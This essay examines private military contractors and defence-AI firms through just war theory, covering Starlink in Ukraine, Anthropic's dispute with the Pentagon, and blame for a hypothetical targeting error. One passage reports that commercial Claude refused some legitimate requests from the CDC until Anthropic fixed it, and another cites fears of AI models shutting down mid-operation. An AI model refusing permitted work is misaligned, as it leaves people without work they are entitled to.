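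Bienvenue and colleagues doubt that defence technology firms are either neutral suppliers or patriots. The value of venture capital deals in defence grew eighteenfold between 2014 and 2023, and American venture capital and private equity firms have put nearly $130 billion into defence technology since 2021. The companies they fund can use a war to test products and then advertise them as "battle-tested". Palantir has claimed that its software drives most targeting in Ukraine, but this claim has had little independent verification. Bienvenue and colleagues also cite analysts who worry that a firm might change its allegiance if it saw better business elsewhere.

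The figures show that a great deal of money is at stake, but not that investors changed what any company did in Ukraine. Anduril, which is still raising private money, is a better example of a venture-backed firm than Palantir, which is now publicly traded. The incentive to advertise seems to make desertion less likely, because a company that left Ukraine would spoil its best advertisement. It gives the company more reason to exaggerate its successes and keep quiet about its failures. In Singer's scheme that is closer to cheating than to abandonment, and an army that cannot inspect the models will struggle to detect it.

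In the 1990s, the poor governments of Angola and Sierra Leone allegedly paid the PMCs that fought for them by selling mineral and oil rights to linked companies, an arrangement Singer called a "Faustian bargain". Similarly, a country at war can offer a software firm combat experience, which other customers will value. This is less harmful than giving away a mine, since Ukraine can share that experience and still keep it. But the firm could use what it learned there to improve products that Ukraine then has to rent.

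Ukraine reduced its dependence by building its own battle-management system, Delta, which began as a digital battlefield map and grew into software that most of the military uses, from front-line soldiers to top commanders. Bienvenue and colleagues attribute the decision to build it partly to a wish to keep direct control of such a central system. Delta is good evidence that a state can replace a commercial platform, contrary to the view that Ford, who co-wrote both essays, puts more strongly in "war as a service". But Ukraine had to build Delta during a war for survival, and it still needed satellites it did not own.

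### Musk and the fleet at Sevastopol

The best-known case of a company limiting a military operation involves Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, and in 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to activate it as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk declined, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

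Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage. Isaacson corrected this after publication, because coverage had never been active in the area. SpaceX had therefore refused to extend a service rather than withdrawn one, which makes the case less like that of Gurkha Security Guards. The practical difference for Ukraine was small. Starlink had greatly increased Ukraine's functional control, but depending on it gave a foreign businessman a share of political control, including a say over whether to attack enemy warships.

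### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a much stronger customer, the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

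On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Anthropic had three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts as a possible source of spying or sabotage.

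The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

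The two rulings bear on different ways a vendor can keep some control after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic's usage restrictions were only contractual. Once Claude was running on national security systems, the company could not access it, see how the Pentagon used it, or enforce its terms by technical means. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority in Washington, was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Training can have a similar effect without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, America's public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

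Katsas's concern is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An army that changes vendors gets a model trained by someone else, with its own unexpected refusals and mistakes.

Avant's point about power moving within the state also applies here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email for three months, negotiating limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a democracy, one might expect the legislature to set those limits.

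### Does a large buyer keep the upper hand?

The case gives some support to the view that dependence is a problem for small countries but not for the Pentagon. Hegseth had other suppliers, and the department has since stopped using Claude and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a loss that no client of Executive Outcomes could have imposed on that company.

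But even the Pentagon could not switch quickly. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the department barred other contractors from using it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of August, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were still moving classified work to other models in September. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's, attributes the delay to Claude being built into several systems, including Maven. Claude was only a component, with several close rivals. Replacing Maven itself would mean replacing the system those components fit into.

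Smaller buyers have fewer options. Hammond-Errey argues in *Architectures of AI* (2026) that American technology companies can increasingly coerce or influence other states' decisions about using force, including by revoking services. The argument is largely theoretical and written from an Australian perspective, but Starlink is a real example of a company influencing a state already at war. Only Washington can threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act, so a foreign army that rents American software may depend on the American government as well as on the vendor.

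A buyer that has more power than its supplier may still use force badly. If Lin is right, the government used its power over a supplier to punish criticism. Political control over the company was strong in that case, but this did not obviously improve social control. A vendor's refusal can be a useful restraint when a government wants to do something reckless, or something the technology cannot do safely. Musk could make a similar defence, since he thought he was preventing a dangerous escalation.

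Anthropic's kind of refusal is still much easier to reconcile with public control of force than Musk's, because an army can plan around a limit it knows about. Anthropic stated general limits in advance, did not object to particular operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Musk refused an urgent request to support a single operation, when Ukraine had no comparable network to use instead.

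Anthropic's refusal was also easier to get around. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies willing to accept its terms, so the refusal may have only delayed the uses Anthropic objected to. Musk's refusal worked because Ukraine had no alternative supplier. A vendor can reliably stop a government only when the government cannot replace it, and such a vendor can stop a justified operation as easily as a reckless one.

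## Whether private supply of force is wrong in itself

A government might control its contractors perfectly and still do wrong by hiring them. Few people would accept criminal trials run by a company, however closely the state supervised it, and war may be similar. Pattison has made one of the fullest cases for avoiding private force. He wrote about companies like Blackwater, and the philosophers who disagree with him mostly wrote about hired soldiers, so applying their arguments to Palantir and Anduril requires inference.

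### Pattison's case

Just war theory is the tradition of moral reasoning about when and how to fight wars. In *Just War Theory and the Privatization of Military Force* (2008), Pattison tested private military companies against three of its requirements. Right intention requires a state to fight for its just cause and not for some other end. Legitimate authority requires whoever wages the war to have the right to do so. Discrimination limits whom soldiers may attack.

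Pattison found that using PMCs is largely consistent with legitimate authority, because the traditional principle is about the leaders who start a war, not the people they send to fight it. But using PMCs does undermine some of the reasons for that requirement. On discrimination, he distinguished contractors whose work is necessary for military force from those who supply what people need simply to live, such as housing. The first kind are more plausibly open to attack. Targeting software is clearly meant to help do harm, so a Palantir engineer may have weaker moral protection from attack than the law provides.

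Pattison's 2014 book separates problems that better regulation could fix from those it could not. The fixable problems include weak laws, unpunished abuses, uncompetitive contracts and too few officials to supervise the work. An American commission found that waste and fraud consumed at least $31 billion of the $206 billion spent on contracts and grants in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Pattison finds the deeper problems at three levels. Individual contractors are more likely than soldiers to be motivated mainly by money. Their employers can turn down work, as the company DSL reportedly did in 1992 when the UN asked it for 7,000 people to protect aid convoys in Somalia. Governments also hire companies to get around democratic limits on going to war. Internationally, a market for force mostly protects those who can pay, and its secrecy weakens the restraint of public opinion.

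Pattison concludes that states should generally avoid private force. This is slightly different from saying that it is wrong in itself, because most of these objections concern what contractors and governments tend to do. According to Vinten's review of *The Morality of Private War*, the book compares volunteer, conscript and private forces using what Pattison calls the Cumulative Legitimacy Approach. Pattison also rejects a popular argument that contractors differ absolutely from soldiers because only soldiers can be required to risk their lives. He thinks commanders could rightly force even unwilling contractors to do so if it would save enough people, but objects that a state has few means of forcing them.

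### Private fighters and private suppliers

The objection about money concerns the motives of the person who fights. Pattison quotes an American contractor in Iraq who found "a possible $1,000 a day tax free" very attractive. When a salaried officer approves a strike that Maven recommended, the motives of Palantir's shareholders seem no more relevant than those of the bomb's manufacturer. But Vinten points out that a mercenary motive may also distort what a contractor tries to achieve, and this can happen wherever a supplier has choices to make. For example, a company that advertises how many targets its software finds has a reason to make the software mark doubtful targets.

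The objection about democratic control could apply to software as well as to private fighters. Pattison notes that the Bush administration used 155,500 contractors in Iraq without asking Congress to approve more troops. If Maven lets a small staff do the work of a much larger one, a government can run a large bombing campaign with fewer troops for the legislature to debate. But this would be equally true if the army's own programmers had written Maven, so the objection applies to any weapon that saves labour, whoever makes it.

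Private supply does add lobbying. Pattison's article cites Anna Leander's argument that PMCs influence how a state defines its interests and may encourage officials to be hawkish. A company can do this without employing fighters, and Palantir has far more money for lobbying than any PMC of the 1990s had.

Force can also be treated as a commodity without private fighters. Pattison's example of force as a commodity is Blackwater, which protected its clients' convoys well but reportedly drove on the wrong side of the road and fired at civilian vehicles. This turned local people against the wider military campaign and made Iraq less secure. Palantir and Anduril do their military business with governments, which are at least supposed to protect a whole population. Rich governments can buy better software than poor ones, but they have always been able to buy better aircraft as well.

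The last objection is that private force makes war easier to start. Hiring contractors spares a government the unpopular decision to send more soldiers, and by July 2007 more than 1,000 contractors had died in Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones can spare it that decision without anyone dying in the soldiers' place. Decision-support systems might also make war easier to start. Filler worries in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that leaders who receive a confident prediction of an enemy attack will feel compelled to strike first. That danger comes from trusting the prediction, so it would be just as great if a government laboratory had written the software.

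### If states may buy guns

Several of these objections would also count against a company that makes fighter jets. *In Defence of Mercenarism* (Fabre 2010), the best-known philosophical defence of hired soldiers, starts from the assumption that a state fighting a just war may buy guns from private manufacturers. Fabre argues that the state may therefore buy soldiers' services too, unless there is a morally important difference between the two.

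Fabre first considers a simpler argument, that people should be free to choose soldiering as a job. She finds it insufficient because a contract needs two parties with the right to make it, and the freedom to choose a job cannot give a state that right. But a state has an interest in defending its own people, or others, against unjust attack, and that interest justifies buying the means to do so.

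She answers the objections about money by pointing out that many regular soldiers join up to escape poverty and some doctors choose medicine for the salary. Even if choosing medicine for the salary were wrong, a patient who needed an operation would still have a right to hire such a doctor. Companies that make medical equipment also profit from suffering, and nobody thinks they should be forbidden to sell it.

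Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, explains why it matters so little to Fabre who fights. Fabre is among the philosophers who think the principles governing violence between individuals also govern war. If a bystander may stop a murderer without the state's permission, it is hard to see why a fighter's employer should matter. Parry replies that a defender may still need the consent of the people being defended. That would limit who can start a war, but not obviously who can supply one.

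Palantir and Anduril could reply to Pattison that states have always bought arms privately. Fabre assumes that this is acceptable when she compares mercenaries to the arms trade, so her analogy cannot establish it. Someone sure that mercenaries are wrong could use the same analogy to condemn the arms trade. Fabre also defends private force only in a just war, under conditions that she says current practice does not meet.

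Fabre also places limits on suppliers, who she says may not knowingly sell surgical instruments to doctors who experiment on unwilling patients. A gun maker may know little about what happens after a sale, but a software company with engineers at the customer's headquarters can learn a great deal and can decline to renew the contract. It therefore has less excuse if the customer uses its product for atrocities. Fabre also thinks that executives of companies supplying crucial military support can be legitimate targets, and can stand trial for war crimes as the German industrialists of Flick, Krupp and IG Farben did in 1947–48. The ICRC reads the law as giving much more protection to people who work for arms makers.

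In *The wrong of mercenarism*, Cordelli (2023) rejects the analogy between guns and soldiers. Unlike a gun maker, who hands over an object, a soldier hands over the authority to decide whether to stay when death is likely. Cordelli thinks a private contract cannot transfer this authority, just as it cannot make someone a slave, so mercenaries must remain free to leave. But a state that can recruit its own soldiers should not normally depend on people who may leave during a battle. Cordelli argues that regular soldiers are different because of their public status.

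Cordelli argues that private combat is wrong even in a just war, but the argument hardly applies to defense-AI firms. Cordelli expressly exempts tasks with little risk of death, such as operating drones, and tasks for which the state can easily find replacements. An engineer in California does not put anyone's life at the army's disposal. A forward-deployed engineer near the front whom the army could not replace is a harder case.

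### Authorizing a war and supplying one

*War and Privatization* (Feldman 2011), an Oxford doctoral thesis, clarifies much of the disagreement by distinguishing between authorizing a war, which means deciding that someone will use force and who that will be, and supplying it, which means carrying out the tasks. Feldman thinks private actors may never authorize war, because they would expose their fellow citizens to retaliation without giving them a say. Fabre leaves authorization to the state and defends only private supply. Part of Pattison's worry about democratic control is that private supply affects authorization by letting leaders fight wars they could not otherwise get approved.

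Feldman would allow contractors to serve in the ranks, and even to kill, but not to command. Commanders must be able to imprison soldiers who disobey, and only public officials should have that power. Senior officers also influence the decision to go to war and make choices that can cause enormous destruction. On this view, a state must reserve discretion, though not killing itself, for public officials. Feldman adds that a right to hire contractors does not make hiring them a good idea, and that current institutions are not good enough to justify it.

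This leads Feldman to amend Fabre's analogy. Suppose an attacker is hiding in a school, and the intended victim pays someone to go in, decide how much danger to impose on the children, and decide whether to shoot. A victim who bought a gun instead would have to make those decisions personally, and Feldman calls avoiding them by hiring a killer "shirked discretion". Hiring is comparable to buying a gun only if the employer makes the important moral decisions and the hired person follows them.

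Targeting software raises the same problem even when only soldiers fire. Somebody has to decide how confident a model must be before it marks a building as a target, and whether missing a rocket launcher is worse than marking a bus by mistake. If the ministry makes these decisions and tests the results, the software is a tool, much like a gun. If it accepts the company's default settings, it has left to the company decisions it should make itself. This seems to be the best reason for treating privately built targeting software differently from a privately built fighter jet. It does not make the sale wrong in itself, since the ministry could take the decisions back.

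### Hired strength

Just war theory also forbids wars that have no reasonable chance of success, because they kill people for nothing. Eckert argues in a chapter of Gentry and Eckert's *The Future of Just War* (2014) that hired forces make this requirement harder to apply. By 1995, rebels had advanced to within 20 kilometres of Sierra Leone's capital. The government hired Executive Outcomes, which helped drive them back, and in November 1996 the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement that required the company to leave. The government had fallen by the following May.

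If a rebel leader had judged the government's strength just before it hired the company, that judgment would have been badly wrong a few months later. Eckert concludes that a state must keep reassessing its chances throughout a war, and that a just war can become unjust when it is no longer winnable. She applies this argument to support companies as well as combat companies, because hiring a driver frees a soldier to fight.

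Software fits her argument well, because an army can get it by signing a contract and lose it when the licence ends. But the effect is probably smaller than in Sierra Leone, where a few hired fighters reversed the course of a war.

Eckert's argument about responsibility begins with the rules that make commanders answerable for their subordinates. These rules assume a military hierarchy, and PMCs are outside it. She notes that under the US Army Field Manual, soldiers cannot give orders to civilian contractors, so the army controls them through the contract. A commander can hardly be responsible for a contractor in the same way as for a sergeant, and the contract may not specify who is responsible instead.

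### A grain store marked as a weapons depot

A hypothetical army uses a system like Maven in a farming region. The vendor trained the model mainly on data from cities, where trucks that arrive at night and leave before dawn have often carried weapons. During the harvest, the model marks a grain store as a weapons depot. An analyst has one minute to check the result and passes it on. The commander approves a strike, which kills nine farm workers asleep inside.

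Filler, who discusses a similar case of software trained in cities but used in rural areas, would blame the people who relied on the software, beginning with the commander. A navy captain is still responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep, and a commander who delegates work to software is responsible in the same way. Filler thinks acting on a recommendation without examining it is as bad as firing on an unverified report. This view seems right if the commander knew it was harvest time and never asked about the trucks.

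The analyst is less to blame. One minute may be enough to notice children playing outside, but not to investigate a pattern of deliveries. If the ministry set that pace, it made proper checking impossible. It also chose to use the system in a region where nobody had tested it. Filler argues that commanders must not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. The ministry is usually better placed than a field commander to find out whether a system meets that standard.

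The engineer shares the blame if they knew where the army would use the model and kept quiet, but may have done nothing wrong if they did not know. If the engineer warned a manager and the company said nothing to the army, most of that blame moves to the company. Fabre notes that contractors can receive conflicting orders from their employers and the military, and thinks rules should require them to follow the military's. A similar rule could require engineers to report dangerous faults directly to the customer.

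Blaming one of these people does not reduce the blame on the others. Feldman holds that someone who pays for a killing remains responsible for it, and that the killer is no less responsible as a result. The same could be true of the commander and the company. The system's logs might show exactly what each of them did, but as Filler points out, a record of how a decision was made is not the same as someone having to answer for it.

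It was much clearer whom to prosecute after Blackwater's guards killed civilians at Nisour Square in 2007. *Modern Mercenaries* (Rosenau, 2015) reports that four guards were convicted in October 2014 of murder, manslaughter and weapons offences, and that the company lost a State Department contract worth $1 billion a year. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

The case shows that courts can hold private fighters responsible, but the convictions took seven years and a president then undid them. The deaths at the grain store would be harder to prosecute, even for a determined government, because nobody there meant to kill farm workers and each person could point to someone else's mistake. A court might find negligence by the company more easily than a crime by any individual. The contract would then matter a great deal, especially if it limited the company's liability or kept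 its test results secret.

### When a drone replaces the hired soldier

Feldman argues that once a commander has removed the discretion from a task, people tend not to care whether a human or a machine performs it, so they should not care much whether the human is a soldier or a contractor. In Feldman's extreme example, a chip in a hired killer's brain gives someone else complete control, and sending out the killer becomes rather like firing a bullet.

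Strict orders make a hired soldier more like a gun. An autonomous weapon reverses this comparison, because its ability to select targets makes it more like a hired soldier. Feldman says a buyer can test a gun and know fairly well how it will behave, but cannot do this with a person. An autonomous drone is somewhere in between, because the army can test it thousands of times, but only in situations the testers thought of.

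Some objections to hired soldiers do not apply to drones. A drone is not motivated by money and cannot run away to save its life. Cordelli's objection does not apply either, since a drone has no life to promise. A drone might also be more restrained than the people it replaced, if it always waited for the enemy to shoot. According to a congressional memorandum cited in Pattison's article, Blackwater's guards fired first in 163 of 195 shooting incidents in Iraq. But a hired soldier can recognise that an order is monstrous and refuse it, while a drone would have to be designed to refuse. Filler makes the related point that machines do not seek revenge but also cannot recognise mercy.

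In another chapter of Gentry and Eckert's book, Sebastian Kaempf argues that soldiers may kill one another because each is in danger from the other, and that the American military undermines this justification when it fights almost without risk. A contractor fighting in Iraq faced that danger, but the owner of an autonomous drone does not. The argument is open to doubt, since a police sniper can be justified in shooting a hostage-taker from a safe distance. It would also apply to a drone built in a state arsenal, so it is not an argument against private supply.

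Private supply matters more when the company controls how the drone selects targets. Feldman counts a firm that sells, maintains and operates weapons as a military contractor, but not one that only sells them. Anduril remains close to an ordinary arms maker if the army writes the targeting rules and tests every update before using it. But if Anduril writes the rules and the army installs updates without testing them, the company is making decisions that Feldman would reserve for public commanders, even though none of its employees fights.
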